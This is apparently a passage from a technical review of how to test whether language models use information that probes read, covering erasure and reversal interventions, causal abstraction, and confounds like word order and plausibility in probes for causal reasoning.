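The simplest way to test whether the model uses the information a probe reads is to erase that information, let the model continue, and compare its predictions before and after the erasure. This method is called amnesic probing. If the predictions stay the same, the model probably didn't need the erased information at that point.

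Suppose a hidden state consists of only two numbers, and four stories produce these states:

| Story | State | First number erased | Direction (2, 1) erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y, about weather | (3, −1) | (0, −1) | (1, −2) |
| X causes Y, about medicine | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (−1, 2) |
| Y causes X, about weather | (−1, −3) | (0, −3) | (1, −2) |
| Y causes X, about medicine | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 2) |

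The first number is positive exactly when X is the cause, so a probe that reads only this number is always right. Setting it to zero makes that probe useless, but a new one can still classify three of the four stories correctly from the second number. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes such remaining information by training a new probe after each erasure and erasing its direction too. Here a second round turns all four states into (0, 0). This erases the topic along with the causal relation, so if the model now answers wrongly, the loss of the topic could be the reason.

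Erasing the direction between the average states of the two classes works better. These averages are (2, 1) and (−2, −1), so the direction, scaled to length 1, is v = (2, 1)/√5. For the first story, v · h = (2 × 3 − 1 × 1)/√5 = √5. The component along v is therefore (v · h)v = (2, 1), and subtracting it, as Ding and Zhang did with their own direction, leaves (3, −1) − (2, 1) = (1, −2). The two weather stories now have the same state, as do the two medicine stories (last column of the table), so the states still encode the topic but no longer encode the causal relation.

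LEACE generalises this step by making the class averages equal, but a nonlinear probe may still find the property. Ding and Zhang also applied LEACE to causal direction.

Real data are seldom as balanced as these four stories. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed that using a probe to remove a concept can leave the concept in place or damage other information, because a probe uses anything that predicts its labels. If the cause comes first in 90 percent of the training stories, the probe's direction will partly track word order. Erasing that direction damages the model's information about word order and may leave some information about the causal relation intact.

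### Reversing the property

Researchers can also reverse a property instead of erasing it. AlterRep, a method built on INLP, pushes the hidden state across the boundary between the classes. In the example, subtracting the component along v twice turns (3, −1) into (−1, −3), the state of the weather story in which Y causes X. Erasure produced (1, −2), which is not the state of any of the stories.

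*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) compared both kinds of intervention in BERT. In a sentence such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb must agree with "boy", not "keys". The researchers tried to change the subject's grammatical number in the hidden state without changing the other noun's. They checked the result with validation probes trained on separate data.

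Completeness measures how fully the intervention changes the target property:

completeness = 1 − D(probe's output after the intervention, intended output)

D is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a reversal, the intended output gives the new value a probability of 1. For an erasure, it gives all k values the same probability. The formula then multiplies D by k/(k − 1) so that the worst possible score is still 0. If there are two values and the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 after an erasure, D is 0.4 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

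Selectivity, which here has a different meaning from Hewitt and Liang's, measures how well the intervention leaves another property alone:

selectivity = 1 − D(output before, output after) / largest possible D

If the probe for the other noun gave "plural" a probability of 0.8 before the intervention and gives it 0.6 afterwards, D is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into reliability, their harmonic mean. In BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting, they found:

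| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | nonlinear reversal | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear reversal | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three nonlinear methods follow the gradient of a multilayer probe until the probe's output switches to the opposite value. They were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in the last three layers. No method was reliable in every layer.

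AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers, so the large gap between them comes from AlterRep reversing the property while INLP erases it. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure is the problem, because no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. The validation probes were never trained on representations of such a subject either, so INLP's low completeness may partly reflect how these probes respond to unfamiliar representations, and not only the information INLP failed to remove.

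BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6 percent of the time, but under most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. However, the intervention was in the last layer, where information about the subject's number is hard to separate from the model's choice of verb. Ding and Zhang's last-layer interventions have the same weakness.

### An intervention without a probe

HDMI (Hidden-state Driven Margin Intervention), a method from Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, chooses its direction from the model's output instead of from a probe. To change "is" to "are", it increases the margin

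margin = score of "are" − score of "is"

In the last layer, each word's score is the dot product of the hidden state with a fixed vector for that word, plus a constant. The margin of "are" over "is" therefore grows fastest along w(are) − w(is), the difference between the two words' vectors. Moving the hidden state along w(are) alone could shrink the margin. If w(is) were twice w(are), for example, this would raise the score of "is" twice as fast as the score of "are".

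On agreement sentences from Wikipedia, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.77 for AlterRep, 0.47 for PGD and 0.42 for FGSM. Khorasani and colleagues describe HDMI as consistently more reliable than earlier methods, but their results include exceptions, such as one set of grammatical tests on which HDMI scored 0.63 in the same model and FGSM scored 0.96.

HDMI is poorly suited to testing whether a model uses a property, because its edits are designed to produce a desired output. Pushing the state from "yes" towards "no" would eventually change any model's answer, even if that answer had not depended on the story. Khorasani and colleagues evaluate the edited states only with validation probes, so high completeness means that a shift chosen to change the next word also changes the probe's output. This could happen whenever the probe's direction overlaps with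 the direction that controls the word, whether or not the model used the property to produce that word.

### Checking a network against a causal model

An interchange intervention sets part of a network to the value it would have on a different input. It is a form of activation patching in which researchers also propose a causal model of the computation and use it to predict the result of each intervention.

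*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The network must output yes if both pairs of inputs match or neither does. The proposed model first determines whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. In the network, two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and both are zero exactly when the first pair matches.

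On the input (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs match and the answer is yes. On (0, 1, 1, 1), the first pair doesn't match. If we copy the values of its two hidden units from this run into the first run, the proposed model predicts no, because now only the second pair matches. If the network's output agrees with the prediction for every such swap, the proposed model is a causal abstraction of the network on these inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the output and the prediction agree.

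A proposed model for a causal question could have one variable for the relation in the story and another for the relation in the question, and answer yes when they match. This allows a useful test:

| Run | Relation in the story | Relation in the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | X causes Y | X causes Y | yes |
| Source of the copied part | Y causes X | Y causes X | yes |
| Original, with the story's relation copied in | Y causes X | X causes Y | no |

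Both ordinary runs output "yes", so copying the answer from the source run would leave the output unchanged. The output should change to "no" only if the copied part contains information about the story itself.

In a language model, the relevant variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore train an invertible map φ from the hidden state to new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and map the result back. The usual method, distributed alignment search, uses a rotation for φ, so each variable corresponds to a set of directions in the original space.

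### Maps that can fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task.

The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that every possible output can be reached from some hidden state at each layer. The first assumption allows a complicated enough map to identify the input from its hidden state and calculate any variable of the proposed algorithm. The second ensures that some state makes the network give the predicted answer, and the map can convert the swapped coordinates into that state. The map can therefore perform all the computation that researchers would attribute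 to the network. The proof also assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable and that the network's layers can accommodate the order of the algorithm's steps.

The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. One task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had a single intermediate variable for the order of the names. With nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent in Pythia language models with random weights. With linear maps, this accuracy followed the 410-million-parameter model's progress on the task much more closely, and was nearly perfect only after full training.

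As in the earlier dispute over powerful probes, one reply concerns generalisation. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to learn it from limited data or apply it to new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names absent from the training data, accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that generalisation and prediction are the best ways to explore which maps to allow. This reply is persuasive if the test inputs differ enough from the training data. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, even in random networks, so a test for causal relations should use events absent from the map's training data.

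Another reply is to allow only linear maps, but *Parasite Features* shows that these can also mislead. Suppose the first number in a hidden state records gender but the model never uses it, while the second determines the verb, which is singular when this number is negative and plural when it is positive. The state is (−1, −0.5) for "man" and (1, −0.5) for "woman", so the model correctly produces "is" for both. Copying only the component along (1, 1)/√2 from "woman" to "man" adds (1, 1) to the state, giving (0, 0.5), and the verb becomes "are". The swap makes it look as if the model gives feminine subjects plural verbs, although it never does so in normal operation.

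Sutter and colleagues found such a false feature in Pythia-1b, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They then tested a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which was whether adding the last digits of two two-digit numbers requires carrying a one. Swapping this variable could change the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81, as predicted. But when they removed the two directions the map had found, accuracy was 98.8 percent, compared with 99.1 percent normally and about the same after removing random directions. The swap could therefore control the answer through directions the model hardly needed for addition, though Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might have compensated for the removal.

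Their paper also reviews an earlier dispute over swaps that work partly through directions the later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues called such results interpretability illusions. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may overlap with these directions, so their involvement does not prove a result false. The addition experiment is stronger evidence because it tests whether the model needs the directions. The same problem could arise with causal relations if a map linked an unused record of which event is the cause to an unrelated direction that pushes answers towards yes or no.

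### Tracking a hidden process

In a hidden Markov model, the hidden state at each step causes both a visible observation and the next hidden state, with some randomness. For example, the weather might be rainy or dry each day, while a diary records only whether the grass was wet. The best predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far, which is called a belief. If earlier entries make rain 30 percent likely today, and grass is wet on 90 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones, an entry of "wet" raises the probability of rain to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or about 66 percent.

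In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave language models long sequences from such processes and trained linear probes to read the correct belief. They then patched the hidden state at the last observation in three ways, each using a run on a different sequence. The first patch copied the whole state, the second copied only the directions in which states vary most, and the third made the smallest change that caused the probe to output the other run's belief. A patch succeeded if the model's top prediction changed to the one implied by the other run's belief.

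All three patches worked in the later layers of Qwen-3-1.7B. The success of the smallest change is good evidence that the model uses something close to the belief. In layers 0 to 2, when the hidden state changed slowly and the observations were noisy, the probe already did well, but even copying the whole state had no effect. This is likely because later layers could collect the original observations again from earlier positions, which the patch did not change.

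The probe also scored highly on OLMo-2-1B, which does this task poorly, but in that model even copying the whole state failed. Copying the whole state in the last layer reproduces the other run's output, so a failure in that layer would mean that the model's ordinary predictions don't follow the belief that the probe reads. Because the belief is a function of the observations, a model can hold the information needed to calculate it without basing its predictions on the belief.

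Dai and colleagues found a similar contrast within Qwen by probing for a simpler prediction, based only on the latest observation. They could read this prediction whether the hidden state changed slowly or quickly. Patching it had almost no effect when the state changed slowly, where a good predictor needs a longer history, but worked nearly as well as patching the belief when the state changed quickly. Across both cases, the most effective patches changed a prediction based on several recent observations. Qwen may therefore use an approximation to the belief, which would correlate with the exact belief closely enough for a probe to read both.

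### Does readable information become useful during training?

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether models begin to use a property later in training than a probe can first read it. It examined six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training checkpoints each, using four kinds of simple question with fixed answer formats. From training step 1,000 onwards, a linear probe could distinguish the answers almost perfectly at every model size. The models' own answers improved much more slowly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the largest model's score rose from 0.52 to 0.91, passing 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

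Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden state and compared the effect with that of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, there was no clear difference. Four early checkpoints showed the opposite of the expected effect, and one other showed the expected effect, which had vanished by the next checkpoint. With 48 comparisons, one positive result could easily be chance. These directions hardly ever became causal, although the paper's subtitle describes representations as readable before they "become causal".

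At the end of training, a step of length 1 was almost half the typical size of the largest model's component along the probe's direction, so the steps were not especially small. But the measurements were too noisy to rule out small effects. The largest average change in the answer score in the study was 0.016, while the noise level was 0.029 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and 0.033 for the 12-billion-parameter one. A partial replication with two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

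The study also doesn't show that the models ignored the property. Their answers improved, so they must have used some relevant information, perhaps along other directions. A direction may work well for reading a property but poorly for changing it. In the example with four stories, the first number separates the two causal relations perfectly, but changing only that number never turns one story's state into another's. The near-perfect probes at step 1,000 may also have relied on the wording of the questions, since the models had learned so little by then. Xun doesn't report a comparison with untrained models, which would test this.

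### What would justify saying "uses"?

To say that a model uses a causal relation, we would first need a probe that can read the relation for events and wordings it wasn't trained on. Researchers would then need to settle on the relevant directions and test them with swaps like the one where the model answers yes in both ordinary runs but the predicted answer after the swap is no. Each swap should change only those directions, in a middle layer, before the model has computed its answer. Neither Ding and Zhang's interventions on causal direction nor Zhong and colleagues' edits to reasoning graphs included such a test.

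The same swap should also change the answers to other questions that depend on the relation, such as whether preventing X would affect Y, but not the answer to a question about which event the story mentions first. If both results hold, the directions are unlikely to be merely pushing the model towards yes or no.

Erasing the directions should then reduce accuracy on causal questions more than on comparable questions about the same stories. If it doesn't, the swap may have worked as the false carry variable did in Llama, or the model may have another copy of the relation. Erasing the relation at several layers and positions at once would help distinguish these possibilities. Until then, a successful swap would show that the directions can control the answer, but not that the model normally relies on them.

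## What must an experiment rule out before it shows causal structure?

Swapping a direction between two runs can show that a model uses it, but not what the direction stands for. If a probe has learned to detect which event a text mentions first, the swap will transfer the order of mention, and the answer may still change just as it would if the direction stood for causation. This is a particular problem with causal language because causes happen before their effects, writers often mention them first and mark them with words like "because", and most causal claims in ordinary text are plausible. A probe can do well by detecting any of these patterns.

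### Does the text settle the direction?

Correlations alone often leave a causal question without a correct answer. Suppose a text reports only how often A and B occur, separately and together. Whatever the numbers, they fit both A → B and B → A, because

P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B)

Both sides equal the probability that A and B occur together. This is why the record of rain and the sprinkler in the first section fitted two opposite graphs, even though the graphs gave different predictions for what would happen if someone forced the sprinkler on.

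Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. When no variables are hidden, graphs are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, which are variables with two causes that are not linked to each other. A graph of two variables can't contain a collider, so A → B and B → A are always equivalent. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) compares two equivalent graphs, the chain A → B → C and the graph A ← B → C, in which B causes both A and C. Both people and language models gave B more causal significance in the chain, so their judgements can't have come from the independences alone.

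The direction of a causal link has to come from an intervention, the order of events in time, a further assumption (such as CREATOR's assumption about noise), or a statement in the text. If a story reports only a correlation, the right answer to "Does A cause B?" is that we can't tell from the story. Ding and Zhang labelled such stories "no". That is reasonable if the question is whether the text supports the claim, but a probe trained on this label could learn to detect a lack of evidence rather than the absence of a causal link.

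### Order of mention

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested how much a model infers from order alone. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 36,000 synthetic scenarios about numbered events. In one version, every sentence named the earlier event first, as in "X preceded Y". In another, every sentence named the later event first, as in "Y followed X". They then compared the probabilities the model gave to three claims: that X causes Y, that Y causes X, and that neither causes the other. The table shows how often it preferred the claim that X causes Y, which would be 33 percent by guessing:

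| Fine-tuning sentences | Claim names X first ("X causes Y") | Claim names Y first ("Y is caused by X") |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The two kinds of training sentence mean the same thing, yet they produce nearly opposite results. Joshi and colleagues scored each claim by the probability of its last event number, so the model may have learned which number tends to follow which rather than a mistaken belief about causes. The pattern was the same when they used claims like "X is related to Y". Llama 2 70B also relied on order, but the 7B model relied on it less when even 10 percent of the training sentences were written in the other order.

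Ordinary text also tends to mention causes before effects. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large collection of training text, for places where the cause and effect from any of 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, appear close together. The cause came first 60.77 percent of the time. A probe that detected only the order of mention would therefore score about 61 percent on such text, clearly above chance in a large test.

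In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) studied the order of events in stories that a model reads in its prompt. They used language models to write roughly 2,500 narratives from chains of events, such as an art exhibition that leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. Some narratives followed the chain, and others reversed it, starting with the final effect. Team members who hadn't seen the chains recovered the right order for 98 percent of a random sample of 100 narratives. GPT-4o answered questions about the forward narratives well but did much worse on the reversed ones, especially when the chains were long.

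When the researchers instead had GPT-4o write out the whole causal graph and took the answers directly from it, accuracy was about equal for both orders. That advantage disappeared when they gave the model both the graph and the narrative. GPT-4o could evidently extract the right structure from a reversed story, so its wrong answers don't show that it failed to represent that structure.

Later studies also find order effects, though not in every model. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) reports that some models did worse when the effect came first, especially when the text only implied the causal relation. On BICAUSE, the main model that Wang and colleagues studied also did worse on reversed chains, particularly in Chinese. To keep a probe from relying on order, researchers can write every event pair in both orders and use equal numbers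 of each in training and testing.

### Order in time

After Joshi and colleagues mixed the order of mention, their models made a different mistake, inferring from "X preceded Y" that X caused Y more often than chance would predict. Larger models did this more often. Given a choice between "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the 7B model chose the causal claim 71 percent of the time. In every test pair, X really was the cause in the underlying graph, so the conclusion was true even though the sentence didn't justify it. Pairs ordered in time but causally unrelated would have made a clearer test.

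A probe could detect which event happened first instead of which event caused the other. Researchers can't balance the order of events as they balance order of mention, because an effect never happens before its cause. They can, however, include pairs in which the earlier event does not cause the later one, so that a probe that always picks the earlier event as the cause gets those pairs wrong.

Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025), in *ExpliCa*, built a dataset for separating causal relations from temporal ones. They took 600 sentence pairs, some related causally, some only in time and some in neither way. They joined each pair with "so", "because", "then" and "after", in both orders, which gives 4,800 items. Fifteen native speakers rated how acceptable each item was, and the connective with the highest rating became the correct answer. Seven language models then had to choose the connective.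 Even the best struggled to reach 80 percent accuracy, and the models tended to confuse temporal relations with causal ones.

People also don't always separate causal from purely temporal relations as the designers intended. Bondielli, Miliani and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Struggle on Explicit Causality in Italian*, translated the dataset and compared its original categories with people's ratings. Raters preferred a causal connective for 48 of the 400 items meant to be related only in time. A probe trained on the designers' categories would therefore have learned from some labels that many readers reject.

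### Connectives

If "because" occurs only in the causal items, a probe can succeed by detecting the word. If every item contains it, the probe can learn to label whatever follows it as the cause. That rule usually works, but it fails on "It must have rained, because the grass is wet", where "because" introduces the effect as evidence for rain. The test should include sentences like this, along with sentences whose connective comes before the effect, such as "so".

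In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) used sentences about invented things to test whether models use the meaning of a connective. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. If "although" replaces "because", the reader can infer that they are not. Replacing "love" with "hate" reverses both inferences.

A probe that ignores the connective and answers yes for "love" and no for "hate" would get every "because" sentence right and every "although" sentence wrong, so a test with only "because" sentences would not reveal the problem. The 17 models that Brubaker and colleagues tested generally beat chance on causal connectives but not on "although" and similar words. Models trained to reason did best but also struggled with "although".

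### Word association and plausibility

The words "smoking" and "cancer" are more strongly associated than "smoking" and "Tuesday", so a probe could separate causal pairs from unrelated ones by word association alone. Miliani and colleagues checked their dataset for this by measuring how often the words in each pair occur together in a large collection of web text. They found no significant difference between causal, temporal and unrelated pairs, although a small difference could still exist.

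Plausibility can also reveal the direction, since smoking causes cancer and not the reverse. Yamin and colleagues measured its effect with chains from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims taken from the web. About 5 percent of the relations conflicted with what the model considered typical, such as a chain in which the erosion of a streambank leads to higher prices. The researchers had a language model write some of the narratives and assembled others from real sentences. Accuracy, in percent, was:

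| How the model answered | Model-written, typical | Model-written, atypical | Real sentences, typical | Real sentences, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 99.8 | 67.2 | 90.9 | 52.1 |
| After written-out reasoning | 99.6 | 73.1 | 89.2 | 57.6 |
| From a graph it extracted first | 99.9 | 98.7 | 97.9 | 93.2 |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because all these narratives mentioned causes before their effects, so a model could have produced the right graph by listing the events in the order it read them. Extraction still worked well in the experiment with reversed narratives, where that shortcut would have given the wrong graph.

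Invented words remove plausibility as a cue. When Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones, the models did significantly better, so some of the models' success with real words came from knowledge of the world. Stories that contradict common sense are a harsher test, because a probe that has learned plausibility will score about 50 percent on invented words but close to zero on stories that reverse the usual causal direction.

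### The expected answer and the template

If a researcher always asks about the true causal direction, the answer is always yes, and a probe at the end of the prompt may detect only that the model is about to output "yes". Asking about both directions after every story makes yes and no equally common. Researchers can also probe the story's tokens, because the causal mask prevents those hidden states from depending on a question that comes later.

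A narrow rule can look general on some templates. Ding and Zhang's probe for a passive template scored 0.938 on an indirect template but 0.500 on the original wording and on a Chinese version. Testing on just one new template could have made the signal look either general or absent, so researchers need to hold out several templates.

### A baseline without the model

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, show how strong a surface cue can be. They gave GPT-2 short sentences in which it had to predict a name, and corrupted the prompts in two ways. They then copied hidden states from the normal runs into the corrupted ones, and trained a classifier to use the effects of this patching to identify the kind of corruption. The classifier was always right, but so was one that used only six surface features of the prompts, without running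 GPT-2, because the two kinds of corruption repeated the names different numbers of times.

The researchers then compared two kinds of corruption with matching name counts. The surface classifier's accuracy fell to 55 percent, where chance is 50, but the corruption could still be identified from the patching effects every time. Balancing the prompts made the original claim more convincing, but it may not have removed every cue. The examples shown in the paper are 11 tokens long for one kind of corruption and 10 for the other, and that difference alone could shift the pattern of effects.

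In a broader test with four kinds of prompt from three tasks, the surface features scored 76.3 percent and the patching effects scored 75.8 percent, where chance is 25 percent, so the internal measurements did no better than the text alone. None of these tasks involves causes in the world, but a probe for causal structure could have the same problem.

### A crossed design

Consider a power cut and an alarm. If the power cut is the cause, we can say so in four ordinary ways:

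| | Cause first | Effect first |
|---|---|---|
| **"result of"** | The result of the power cut was the alarm. | The alarm was the result of the power cut. |
| **"reason for"** | The power cut was the reason for the alarm. | The reason for the alarm was the power cut. |

"Result of" comes just before the cause, and "reason for" comes just before the effect. Swapping the two events gives four more sentences, in which the alarm causes the power cut. These are less plausible, so the eight sentences cover every combination of order, connective and plausibility.

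Now suppose that an ordinary collection of such sentences mentions the cause first 80 percent of the time, uses "result of" 70 percent of the time, and describes the plausible direction 80 percent of the time. Simple rules for picking the cause would score:

| Rule | Ordinary collection (%) | Crossed design (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The event mentioned first | 80 | 50 |
| The event right after the connective | 70 | 50 |
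| The more plausible cause | 80 | 50 |
| Whichever event most of these rules pick | 86 | 50 |

The last row assumes that the three cues are independent in the ordinary collection. A probe can score above 50 percent in the crossed design only if it has information about how the connective relates the two events, since that is how the sentence expresses causal direction.

All eight sentences about a pair of events should go into the same set, either training or testing. Holding out a connective gives a sharper test. If a probe trained only on "result of" has learned to pick the event right after the connective as the cause, it will score zero on "reason for", so a score that low would point to this shortcut.

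This design tests direction, but not whether a probe can tell a direct cause from a common one. For that, we can compare two stories:

- The power cut was the result of the storm. The alarm was the result of the power cut. The delay was the result of the storm.
- The power cut was the result of the storm. The alarm was the result of the storm. The delay was the result of the power cut.

Two stories each describe a power cut, an alarm and a delay. In the first, the power cut caused the alarm, while the power cut and the delay have a common cause. In the second, the power cut caused the delay, while the power cut and the alarm have a common cause. Both stories contain the same words the same number of times, so a classifier that only counts words can't do better than 50 percent on "Did the power cut cause the alarm?" If both stories also state that the power cut came before the alarm and the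 delay, a rule that always picks the earlier event as the cause scores 50 percent too.

The two sets need separate scores. A probe might always get the direction right but treat every pair with a common cause as cause and effect. It would score 100 percent on the first set and 50 percent on the second, and the average of 75 percent wouldn't show that its errors all come from pairs with a common cause.

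### How many items are enough?

Ding and Zhang's probe classified all 24 stories correctly in each of their stricter families. If its true accuracy were 86 percent, it would still get 24 out of 24 with probability

0.86²⁴ ≈ 0.027

or about 2.7 percent. By the usual 95 percent standard, a perfect score on 24 items is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of about 86 percent. It would take 72 correct answers out of 72 to rule out an accuracy of 95 percent or less.

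This assumes that the items are independent. Twenty-four stories from one template with different nouns are closer to one test repeated 24 times, and the eight sentences about the power cut and the alarm aren't independent either. Researchers should base the margin of error on the number of event pairs and templates, not sentences.

### Does balancing make the text unnatural?

People rarely write that an alarm was the reason for a power cut, and a model may process such a sentence differently from ordinary text. Order and plausibility are also evidence about causes, so using them to interpret a vague passage is not a mistake. A design built on explicit statements also leaves out much of what makes real text difficult. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared texts by how many of the events in the correct causal graph they mention. The models'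 F1 scores were about half as high on the least explicit texts as on the most explicit ones.

Unnatural wording is mainly a problem when a probe fails, because the model might have handled the same relation well in ordinary prose. A success is harder to explain away, provided the odd wording doesn't itself reveal the label. Researchers can also measure how odd the text is, for instance with acceptability ratings like those Miliani and colleagues collected. Order and plausibility are reasonable grounds for a guess when a text is vague, but they shouldn't override a clear statement such as "the alarm caused the power cut."

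Researchers can also balance the scores instead of the text. Suppose 800 natural sentences mention the cause first and 200 mention the effect first. A probe that detects only order gets all of the first group right and all of the second wrong. Its overall accuracy is 80 percent, but the average of the two groups' accuracies is 50 percent. This method works only for cues that researchers have thought of and labelled, and it needs enough examples of the rarer combinations.

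The best test would probably be to train a probe on the crossed design, where the known shortcuts don't help, and then test it on natural passages about new events. If the probe also beat a classifier given only the words of those passages, it would no longer be a good objection that the training text is unnatural.
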